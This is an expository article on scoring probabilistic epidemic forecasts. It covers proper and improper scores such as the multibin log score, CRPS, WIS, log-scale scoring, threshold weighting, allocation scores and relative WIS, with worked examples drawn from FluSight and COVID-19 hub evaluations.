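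The best misreport can be much further from the forecaster's real belief than this. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster thinks the peak is most likely to come in week 2. The last two columns of the table show the total probability counted if the peak comes in each week.

| Peak week | Belief | Best report | Counts if honest | Counts with best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
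| 3 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.925 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

The expected score is −0.417 for the honest forecast and −0.256 for the misreport. A hospital that relied on the misreport would rule out week 2, which the forecaster thinks has a 60% chance.

This happens because adding up neighbouring bins blurs the forecast. Apart from a constant, the multibin score is the ordinary log score of a forecast in which each bin's probability has been averaged with its neighbours'. Since the ordinary log score is proper, the forecaster does best when this blurred forecast matches their belief as closely as possible, so they must submit a forecast sharper than their belief.

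Bracher also tried this on real forecasts submitted by the Los Alamos National Laboratory for the whole United States in 2016–17. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For visits one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which raises the geometric mean of the credited probability from 74% to 83%. The altered forecasts had many separate spikes with gaps between them, so they would have been of little use to a health department. Bracher strongly doubts that any team deliberately cheated. But teams often tune their models to the score used to evaluate them, and this could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

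Nicholas Reich and colleagues, a group of forecasters and CDC scientists, replied that the score was useful in public health. When they had earlier used it to compare influenza models, they had acknowledged that it was improper. They argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance", since a forecast within half a percentage point is close enough for most decisions. Other supporters added that later corrections to the data hardly changed the scores.

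These are good reasons to publish the multibin score but weaker reasons to rank teams by it. Bracher suggested evaluating forecasts with a proper score and reporting something easier to interpret alongside it, which would have met most of the organisers' concerns. According to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021), CDC responded to the exchange by counting only the observed bin from the 2019–20 season onwards. Reich and Evan Ray, who had both signed the reply, later wrote the paper on interval scores with Bracher.

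### The continuous ranked probability score

There is a proper way to give credit for near misses. The Ebola study asked whether cases would reach each of four thresholds. Someone could ask the same question about every possible threshold and add up the Brier scores. The result is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx,

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For whole-number counts, a sum replaces the integral. Each Brier score is proper, so the total is proper too.

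An equivalent formula makes the score easier to understand:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is a discount for admitting uncertainty. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one number gets no discount, and the CRPS is then simply the absolute error. It is in the same units as the data, so a CRPS of 12 for a hospital means 12 admissions.

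The CRPS and the log score penalise overconfidence very differently. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster gets the mean right but the standard deviation wrong. The expected CRPS is 8% worse than for the correct forecast if the forecaster's standard deviation is half the true value, and 16% worse if it is double. The log score instead penalises the narrow forecast more, adding 0.81 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.32 for the wide one. A team that is unsure how wide to make its intervals would therefore be tempted to lean towards narrower intervals under the CRPS and wider ones under the log score.

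### The interval score and the WIS

If forecasters submit only some intervals, nobody can calculate the exact CRPS or log score. The interval score needs just one central interval. For an interval from l to u with level 1 − α, it is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and just the width, u − l, if y lies inside. Each admission outside a 50% interval costs 4 points, because α is 0.5. Outside a 90% interval it costs 20.

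These multipliers make the score proper. If the forecaster raises the upper limit by one admission, the interval becomes one unit wider, which always adds 1 point to the score. The change also removes 2/α points whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The expected reduction equals the increase when the probability of an outcome above the limit is α/2, as it should be for a central interval. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

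The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median, m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_(α_k)] / (K + ½).

Take the two forecasters who both predicted 100 admissions. Forecast A has a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 50 to 160. Forecast B has a 50% interval of 60 to 150 and a 90% interval of 20 to 260. If the hospital admits 170 patients, A's calculation is:

- median: ½ × 70 = 35
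- 50% interval: 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 50) = 60
- 90% interval: 0.05 × (110 + 20 × 10) = 15.5

The terms for A total 110.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 44.2. For B, the three terms are 35, 0.25 × (90 + 4 × 20) = 42.5 and 0.05 × 240 = 12. They total 89.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 35.8. If the hospital admits 105 instead, A scores 7.2 and B scores 14.8.

The WIS is the sum of dispersion, which comes from the interval widths, and penalties for overprediction and underprediction. The error of the median counts as overprediction if the median is above the observed value and as underprediction if it is below.

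| Forecast and outcome | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 170 admissions | 6.2 | 0 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| B, 170 admissions | 13.8 | 0 | 22.0 | 35.8 |
| A, 105 admissions | 6.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| B, 105 admissions | 13.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 14.8 |

B's wider intervals give it a width penalty 7.6 points larger than A's every week, and B makes up the difference only when admissions are far from 100. A scores better for any outcome between 61 and 139, so which forecaster does better over a season depends on how often admissions fall outside that range.

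Bracher and colleagues use the same split to compare two statistical models from the 2016–17 FluSight season, KCDE and SARIMA. For forecasts one week ahead, KCDE's average WIS was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35. The intervals were about equally wide, so nearly all of KCDE's advantage came from smaller penalties for observations outside the intervals. Yet KCDE had worse coverage, because its 80% intervals contained every observation, while SARIMA's contained 88%.

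### Why the WIS approximates the CRPS

The limits of the intervals, together with the median, are quantiles of the forecast. With the weights above, the WIS is also the plain average of a penalty for each quantile:

QS_τ = 2τ(y − q_τ) if y > q_τ, and 2(1 − τ)(q_τ − y) otherwise,

where q_τ is the quantile at level τ. For forecast A and 170 admissions, the penalties for the five quantiles are 12, 45, 70, 75 and 19, and their average is again 44.2. The CRPS is the average of the same penalty over *all* levels between 0 and 1. Adding more evenly spaced quantiles therefore brings the WIS closer to the CRPS.

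The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles: 1%, 2.5%, every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. The next table compares the scores for a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 20.

| Admissions | Absolute error | Log score | CRPS | WIS with 23 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 120 | 20 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 160 | 60 | 8.4 | 48.7 | 45.0 |
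| 200 | 100 | 16.4 | 88.7 | 85.0 |

The WIS is 4% to 11% lower than the CRPS, because the four outermost quantiles usually have small penalties and pull the average down. This has little effect on comparisons if every team submits the same quantiles. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 FluSight models both ways, the results agreed almost perfectly.

The WIS agreed much less closely with the log score. Two models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, did fairly well on the WIS but very badly on the log score. Their central forecasts were quite accurate, but their distributions were too narrow and gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. The same three models, including one from Los Alamos, still ranked best under every score. The WIS also agreed very closely with the old multibin score, so it appears to provide much of the leniency that the FluSight organisers wanted without rewarding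 forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.

### Quantiles and the loss of the tails

Bins work for seasonal influenza because decades of data show what range to expect. In the spring of 2020, nobody knew whether a state would report ten COVID-19 deaths a week or several thousand, and covering New York's range with bins narrow enough for Wyoming would have taken far too many. Forecasters can report quantiles without first agreeing on a range, so the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected those. FluSight also changed its scoring, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* uses the log score for the seasons in which teams forecast influenza-like illness and the WIS for the later seasons of hospital admissions.

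Quantile forecasts leave out what the forecaster believes about extreme outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both put their 99% quantile at 300 admissions. One thinks 400 is practically the limit, and the other sees a 1 in 200 chance of more than 2,000. If their other submitted quantiles also agree, their forecasts are identical and receive the same WIS whatever happens, even though the difference matters to a hospital planning for the worst.

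A log score can't be recovered from the quantiles either without guessing the shape of the tails. These guesses would often matter, because with 50 states even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect one outcome a week to fall outside the 98% intervals, and those outcomes have a large effect on the average log score.

The WIS also penalises outcomes in the tails fairly mildly. Once the count is above every submitted quantile, each further admission adds exactly one point, however unlikely the forecaster thought it was. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. If patients then need 190 beds, the first forecast has a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its heavier tail put a little more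 probability on 190. The second has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3). These WIS values are from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*, which replaced slightly lower ones.

A hospital would probably prefer the second forecast, which has the better WIS. If it had prepared for the 95% quantile, it would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first. However, Bracher and colleagues accept that the log score may be the better choice where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

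A proper score stays proper when averaged over weeks and places. But the WIS grows with the counts, so large states and the weeks around the peak dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an error of 200 deaths matters more than an error of 2. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues question whether raw counts are always the best scale and also score the logarithms of the counts.

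### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, doubts that scores of this kind are fit for comparing forecasters. His first example in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Cooke, 2022) is an expert who gives heads a probability of ½ on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 for each toss, however the coin lands, so the expert gets the same total for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails.

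The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that an average score does not test calibration. If the expert were right, a run of 100 heads would have a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and any calibration check would expose the problem. The score is still useful for comparing forecasters. After 100 heads, a rival who gave heads a 90% chance would score 0.01 per toss and easily beat the expert.

Cooke's second example concerns the interval score itself. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who claims that the single point 0.5 is a 40% interval has an expected score of 0.83, which is better because lower scores are better, even though that interval will practically never contain the outcome.

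However, this comparison mixes two levels. An honest central interval of level 1 − α has an expected score of 1 − α/2 here, so honest experts also get lower scores at lower levels. The fair comparison for the false 40% interval is the honest 40% interval, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.70.

| Claimed level | Honest interval | Expected score | Single point 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
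| 40% | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.00 |

At every level, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly. Cooke acknowledges that requiring 90% intervals from everyone would rule out the example. Forecast hubs do essentially this by fixing the levels and requiring every team to submit all of them.

Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, gives a third example that is harder to dismiss. It keeps the same uniform outcome and compares two wrong forecasts. One is uniform from 0 to 0.7, so 30% of outcomes fall where it has zero probability. The other is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, so 60% do. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197.

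The CRPS is still proper, because the true distribution would score 0.167, better than either forecast. The two forecasts tie because the first is centred too low, the second is centred correctly but is more overconfident, and the CRPS happens to penalise the bias and the extra overconfidence equally. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first, not how the other forecasts rank, and in a real epidemic every forecast is wrong to some degree. An agency that worries about surprises could reasonably prefer the first of Cooke's forecasters, even though the CRPS scores the two equally.

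The remedy is to report calibration next to the score. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports both coverage and relative WIS, which compares each model's WIS with that of the others. The models with high coverage often, but not always, had the best relative WIS. Coverage was lowest for 30 December 2023, around the peak in hospital admissions.

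## How scale and purpose change which model looks best

Two proper scores can rank the same imperfect models differently, so a health agency has to decide which errors matter before it picks a score. Which errors matter depends partly on the scale used to measure them and partly on what the agency will do with the forecasts.

### Large places and peaks dominate raw counts

Large states and peak weeks dominate an average WIS computed on raw counts because their absolute errors tend to be larger. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 admissions in a large state that then has 2,000, and 100 in a small state that then has 200. Both predictions are half the true number, but the absolute errors are 1,000 and 100, so the large state counts ten times as much in the average.

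Bosse and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the observed count before scoring. On that scale the two errors are equal, at ln 2 = 0.69. They applied the idea to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, with these averages:

| Target | Weekly count | WIS on raw counts | WIS on log counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 61,979 | 15,840 | 0.27 |
| Deaths | 220 | 31 | 0.23 |

If someone averaged the raw scores for cases and deaths together, the death forecasts would hardly affect the result.

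A hub can rescore its existing quantile forecasts on the log scale, because the logarithm of the 90% quantile is the 90% quantile of the logarithm. The new score is close to a relative error, so a median that is 10% too high has an error of about 0.1. Predicting double the observed value also gives the same size of error as predicting half of it, whereas the ordinary percentage error is 100% for double and 50% for half.

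Log errors also have an epidemiological meaning. If a count grows at an average rate r for t weeks and the forecaster expected the rate r̂, then

|ln ŷ − ln y| = t × |r̂ − r|,

so the log scale measures the error in the growth rate, multiplied by the horizon. Take a hospital system with 100 admissions a week, doubling every two weeks, which reaches 400 after four weeks. One forecaster expects no growth and predicts 100. Another expects a doubling every week and predicts 1,600. Both miss the weekly growth rate by 0.35, and both have a log error of 1.39. Their raw errors are 300 and 1,200, so raw counts penalise the overestimate of growth four times as heavily.

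### Square roots, zeros and the order of the steps

The square root is a milder alternative. In the example of the two states, it makes the large state's error about three times the small state's, instead of ten times. Which transformation evens out the scores depends on how uncertainty grows with the count. For an ideal, roughly normal forecast, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation. Logarithms therefore make the expected score the same for large and small counts if σ is proportional to the expected count, and square roots do so if the variance is proportional to it, as in a Poisson distribution.

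In the European data, Bosse and colleagues found that the WIS rose roughly as the median forecast to the power 0.83 to 0.89. This is closer to 1, where a logarithmic transformation is appropriate, than to 0.5, where a square root is. Expected scores for case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 still differed by a factor of more than ten after a square-root transformation, but by a factor of about two after a logarithmic one.

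Zero has no logarithm, so in practice the formula is ln(x + a), with the same small number a added to every forecast and observation. Bosse and colleagues use a = 1. The choice of a has little effect on counts more than five times as large as a, but a large effect near zero. With a = 1, an interval from 0 to 20 cases is as wide on the log scale as one from 1,000 to about 21,000. With a = 10, it is only as wide as one from 1,000 to about 3,000.

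Forecasts and observations have to be transformed before they are scored. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself produces a score that is no longer proper, because the logarithm shrinks the largest penalties and so penalizes overconfidence less. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the true spread was 1, but reporting a spread of 0.9 gave the best score. Dividing a score by the count that later occurs can also make it improper, but dividing by the last count known when the forecast was made does not.

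### Which models moved

Bosse and colleagues compared seven models on forecasts for 32 countries, made between March 2021 and December 2022. For any single forecast, the models usually ranked similarly on the natural and log scales. When scores were averaged over many forecasts, the rankings differed considerably between the scales, mainly because each scale gave different weights to different weeks and countries. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both. The ILM-EKF model did better for cases on the log scale, which penalised its overshooting less. The baseline did worse on the log scale because its intervals often reached down to zero.

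The scale affects which weeks count most in scoring the ensemble's forecasts for Germany. On raw counts, the forecasts received heavy penalties around the peak in May 2022, when they still predicted a rise although cases were already falling. On the log scale, the missed rise from low numbers in July 2021 was penalised more heavily. To keep the illustration clear, Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a very small number of wildly wrong forecasts. They note that an evaluation meant to rank models should usually keep such forecasts.

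CDC's influenza forecasts show that changing the scale can greatly change one model's score without changing which models rank highest. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that in each season the same five models ranked highest on both raw and log counts. But in 2022–23 a mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts, the worst of 18 models, and 0.82 on log counts, clearly better than the baseline's 1. It most likely made some very large errors when admissions were high and was reasonably good otherwise.

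### The case for raw counts

Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring raw counts because larger errors matter more. This reasoning fits decisions such as preparing beds. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) shows how the WIS on raw counts follows from such a decision. A planner pays C for each bed prepared and loses L for each patient who finds no bed. The cheapest plan is to prepare for the quantile at level 1 − C/L, which is the 95% quantile if L is 20 times C. Compared with knowing the need in advance, using the forecaster's quantile adds a cost proportional to the quantile penalty in the WIS. The WIS therefore averages the losses, measured in beds, of planners with different costs.

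Log scores can also give too much weight to places with few cases, where much of the error is due to chance. Bosse and colleagues recommend using them alongside raw scores. An agency has good reason to look first at the log scores if it is watching for the start of a wave, and at the raw scores if it is buying hospital beds.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the peak weeks, picked out after the season, rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Officials and journalists often judge forecasters this way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part, scaled so that the total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part, another ignores it, and an "extremist" knows it but adds 2.5 to every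 forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores it | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores best when forecasts are judged only on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes are large partly by chance, so even the best possible forecast will usually look too low in hindsight. Forecasters must then choose between reporting what they believe and looking good after a catastrophe. The problem fades when outcomes are highly predictable, so it should be worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead.

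Giving peak weeks extra weight while still scoring the others doesn't solve the problem. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a distribution proportional to w(y) × g(y) instead of their actual belief g(y). Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a surge, and surge weeks count nine times as much as others. Under the log score, the forecaster's best report is then a 50% chance of a surge.

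*Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression* (2026) still uses such weights. It introduces error measures that weight each week by the observed rise in cases and give no weight to weeks in which cases fell. This emphasis is sensible because health departments most need to act when cases are rising. But suppose there were 100 cases last week and a forecaster thinks 80 and 140 are equally likely this week. Only the rise would count, so the best forecast under these measures is 140, although the expected number is 110. As with PIT histograms, the remedy is to group the weeks by something known beforehand, such as the forecast itself.

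### Threshold-weighted scores

A proper way to emphasise large outbreaks is to put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared error at each threshold z by a weight chosen in advance:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1(z ≥ y))² dz.

If w(z) is 1 above some level and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast probabilities for counts above that level, but it still includes every week, even quiet ones.

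A hypothetical hospital can cope with 100 admissions a week. It gets 150 in 30% of weeks and 60 in the rest. An honest forecaster states those probabilities every week, while an alarmist always predicts 150 with certainty. The scores below put all the weight on values above 100.

| Forecaster | Week with 150 | Week with 60 | Average over all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
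| Alarmist | 0 | 50 | 35 |

The alarmist scores best if the hospital looks only at surge weeks, but does far worse than its competitors once false alarms count. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist likewise ranks last under the threshold-weighted score.

The same result comes from replacing every value below 100 with 100, in both the forecast and the data, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. A hub could do this with quantiles. Taking logarithms is also a form of threshold weighting, with w(z) = 1/z, so it emphasises low thresholds, whereas the hospital's weighting emphasises high ones.

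This emphasis discards information about forecasts below the threshold. The forecaster who ignored the predictable part scored 0.019, almost level with the best forecaster's 0.018, because their forecasts differed mostly in that range. Lerch and colleagues also found in their first experiments that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on ordinary scores at telling a correct forecast from a wrong one, even with the focus on extremes. Threshold weighting may not make the better model easier to find, so it makes most sense when high counts matter more to the user.

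For forecasts that consist of a single number, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one, which is to split familiar errors, such as the squared error, into parts for different ranges of outcomes. The part for high values treats misses and false alarms unequally, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out. With a threshold of 100, this part of the squared error is 400 when the forecast is 80 and the outcome is 120, but 1,200 when the forecast is 120 and the outcome is 80. A model tuned to this score may therefore predict extremes too rarely.

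### When is a forecast close enough to use?

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, start from the largest error a user can absorb, which they call δ. The error of a single-number forecast x becomes

min(|x − y|/δ, 1),

so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless, however much further off the forecast may be. For an interval of level 1 − α, they multiply the interval score by α/(2δ) and again cap the result at 1. The Weighted Contextual Interval Score (WCIS) is the plain average of these values for the median and all the intervals.

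The earlier forecast had a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 50 to 160. If the hospital can add or remove 50 beds in time and 105 patients arrive, the scores for the median, 50% interval and 90% interval are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.11, and their average, the WCIS, is 0.14. If 170 patients arrive instead, the first two scores reach the cap of 1, the third is 0.31, and the WCIS is 0.77.

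Marshall and colleagues tried the score on bed forecasts for 42 Maryland hospitals, ranging from 30 to 919 beds, between July 2021 and July 2022. They set δ by multiplying the hospital's average daily change in capacity, counting only days with a change, by the number of days ahead. At their example hospital, forecasts 14 days ahead generally scored better than forecasts two days ahead, despite their wider intervals, because the hospital had longer to correct a mistake. The scores are a reasonable measure of usefulness, but they don't show that the longer forecasts were more accurate.

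The cap makes the WCIS improper, and Marshall and colleagues warn against using it in competitions. For the forecaster who gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 10, 20 and 60 admissions, with δ = 10, reporting the median of 20 has an expected error of 0.7, while reporting 10 has an expected error of 0.6. The WCIS penalises a miss of 50 no more than a miss of 10, so the forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting the most likely number than by reporting the median.

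### Scoring the allocation

The allocation score of Gerding and colleagues also starts from a use, but it is proper. An official has K beds to divide among several places and uses the forecast to keep the expected number of patients without a bed as low as possible. The best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough beds. If one place were more likely to run short than another, moving a bed there would lower the expected shortage. The official therefore finds the level τ at which the τ-quantiles of all the places add up to K, and gives each place its quantile, x. When the needs y are known, the score is

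Σ max(0, y − x) − max(0, Σy − K),

where the sums run over places. The first term is the unmet need. The second is the part that nobody could have avoided, because there were too few beds in total. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose an official has 150 beds for two hospitals, North and South. North turns out to need 100 and South 50. In both models' forecasts, the 50% interval extends 20% either side of the median, and the 90% interval extends 50% either side. Assume the whole distribution scales with the median, so the official divides the beds in proportion to the medians.

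| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for North | 90 | 70 |
| Median for South | 60 | 35 |
| WIS, North | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| WIS, South | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Average WIS | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Beds for North and South | 90 and 60 | 100 and 50 |
| Allocation score | 10 | 0 |

Model 1 has about half the WIS of Model 2 and also scores better on log counts, yet its allocation leaves ten patients in North without a bed while ten beds stand empty in South. Model 2's forecasts are far too low for both hospitals, but they correctly put North's need at twice South's. The allocation score depends mainly on this relative need, not the overall level. If the official also had to decide how many beds to buy, Model 2 would be the worse guide because its medians add up to only 105.

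Gerding and colleagues tested the score on forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, made 14 days ahead during the first Omicron wave. They imagined 15,000 units of some resource and one unit needed per admission. For 3 January 2022, when there were 19,581 admissions, five of the results were:

| Model or rule | Allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
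| Division by population | 865 | – |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Allocations based on its forecasts would have given too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

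Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed more closely, with the same four models at the top and the same five at the bottom. Dividing the supply by population, which needs no forecast, led to an average of 464 units of avoidable shortage. The hub's ensemble did better, with an average of 389, but no individual model beat the population rule.

The exercise was hypothetical, and nobody had told the forecasters about this score. Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 submitted quantiles, and doing this after submission makes the score improper. A hub could avoid this problem by announcing the scoring rule and collecting allocations directly. Scores also depend on the supply, K, and are highest when it is close to need. If K is uncertain, the evaluator can average the score over a range of values. The method does not account for fairness between places, and it doesn't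 suit preventive vaccines, because they change the need being forecast.

### Trends and peaks as separate targets

Some users care more about whether admissions will rise or fall than about how many there will be. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) forecast a likely national increase, with 5,400 to 26,800 admissions in the week ending 27 December. Because that interval is so wide, the direction may well be more useful than the numbers.

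CDC has defined five trend categories, from "large decrease" to "large increase". Software documented in R-universe's *Forecasting Influenza in Support of Public Health Decision Making* converts forecasts of admissions into these categories, using changes in both the count and the rate per 100,000 people. The rate allows small and large states to have the same thresholds. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* derives thresholds of this kind from past weekly changes in hospitalisation rates. FluSight changed its thresholds for the 2024–25 season, according to R-universe, so category scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

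The log score ignores the order of categories because it uses only the probability assigned to the one that occurred. If a large increase occurs, two forecasters who each gave it a 20% chance get the same log score, even if one put the other 80% on "increase" and the other put it on "large decrease". The ranked probability score, which applies the idea of the CRPS to ordered categories, gives them 0.64 and 2.56 respectively, where lower is better. Any category score also depends on sharp cutoffs. If a "large increase" starts at 20 extra admissions, a forecast of 19 is in the wrong category when 21 occur, although it would be an excellent forecast of the count.

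The height of the peak matters for planning the season's maximum capacity, but separate weekly forecasts don't show how high it will be. Suppose a forecaster is sure that admissions will reach 400 in one of the next four weeks, each equally likely, and will be 200 in the other three. The median forecast is then 200 for every week, even though the peak is certain to be 400. Hubs therefore need to ask for the peak separately or collect whole simulated seasons. *Model output*, from hubdocs, gives an example of a hub that collects quantiles for the weekly rate but a probability for each possible peak week.

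Peaks provide little evidence about a forecaster, because each place has only one per season and neighbouring places often peak at about the same time. An evaluator also has to choose which forecasts of the peak to score. Scoring only those made before the peak excludes the easy ones made after it, but brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because it selects weeks by an outcome unknown at the time. A forecaster who rightly gave a 20% chance that the peak had already passed would look wrong in every week scored. Scoring all forecasts made by a fixed date, such as 1 December, avoids this problem.

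## Ranking models fairly when forecasts are missing and dependent

Few teams forecast every place in every week. Some join a hub halfway through a season, some cover only part of the country, and some miss deadlines. In the 2022–23 influenza season, only two of the 16 team models that Mathis and colleagues evaluated had a complete set of forecasts. Models also tend to go wrong in the same weeks and places, so even a large set of scores may not show which model is better.

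### Why raw averages mislead

Because the WIS grows with the counts, a model's average score depends on which weeks it covers. In this example, model B has no forecasts for the two weeks with high counts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | – | – | 9 |

B's average is less than half of A's, yet A did better in both weeks that B forecast. Averages can also mislead when models cover different places. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) averaged scores over the 50 states and left out territories such as Guam. Models often correctly predicted few or no deaths there, so including the territories would have favoured the teams that covered them.

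In Mathis and colleagues' results for 2022–23, adjusting for missing forecasts reversed how two models compared with the baseline, which had an average WIS of 67.7. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts and had a better average, 61.1, but after adjustment it was 5% worse than the baseline. VTSanghani-ExogModel submitted 80% and had a worse average, 72.3, but after adjustment it was 2% better than the baseline.

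### How relative WIS works

The adjustment in those figures is relative WIS. For each pair of models i and j, the evaluator averages both models' scores over the forecasts that both submitted, and takes the ratio:

θᵢⱼ = (average WIS of i) / (average WIS of j).

The next step is the geometric mean of a model's ratios against all M models, including itself:

θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢ_M)^(1/M).

Dividing θᵢ by the baseline's value gives the relative WIS. A value of 0.80 means about 20% less error than the baseline. For the example, the calculation is:

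| | Against baseline | Against A | Against B | Geometric mean | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 25/20 = 1.25 | 10/9 = 1.11 | 1.116 | 1 |
| Model A | 20/25 = 0.80 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.893 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/8 = 1.13 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.90 |

A now correctly ranks ahead of B. Including the comparison of each model with itself keeps the results equal to the models' actual ratios to the baseline. Without it, the order would be the same, but the results would be 0.72 and 0.85.

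*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which documents a widely used scoring package, advises against averaging scores before making the pairwise comparisons. Doing so here would make the software compare B's 9 with the baseline's 25 and report 0.36.

The reference can be an ensemble instead of a simple baseline. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* compares ensembles that were available on different dates, and scales the results against a replica of the hub's own ensemble.

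### Where the method breaks down

The geometric mean gives every pair of models equal weight, so a ratio based on two weeks of shared forecasts counts as much as one based on seventy. A pair with no forecasts in common has no ratio.

The result also depends on who else takes part. Add a model C that scores 5, 5, 40 and 40 in the four weeks:

| | Average WIS | Relative WIS without C | Relative WIS with C |
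|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Model C | 22.5 | – | 0.78 |

B now appears worse than the baseline, although it beat the baseline in both weeks it forecast. This is partly reasonable, because C's score was half the baseline's in those weeks, which suggests that the baseline was easy to beat then. Cramer and colleagues include the other models to adjust for that. C's lead over A is harder to defend. Both forecast all four weeks, and A's average score is lower. C ranks ahead only because its comparison with B covers just the two weeks in which C did well. When two models have complete records, comparing them directly is safer.

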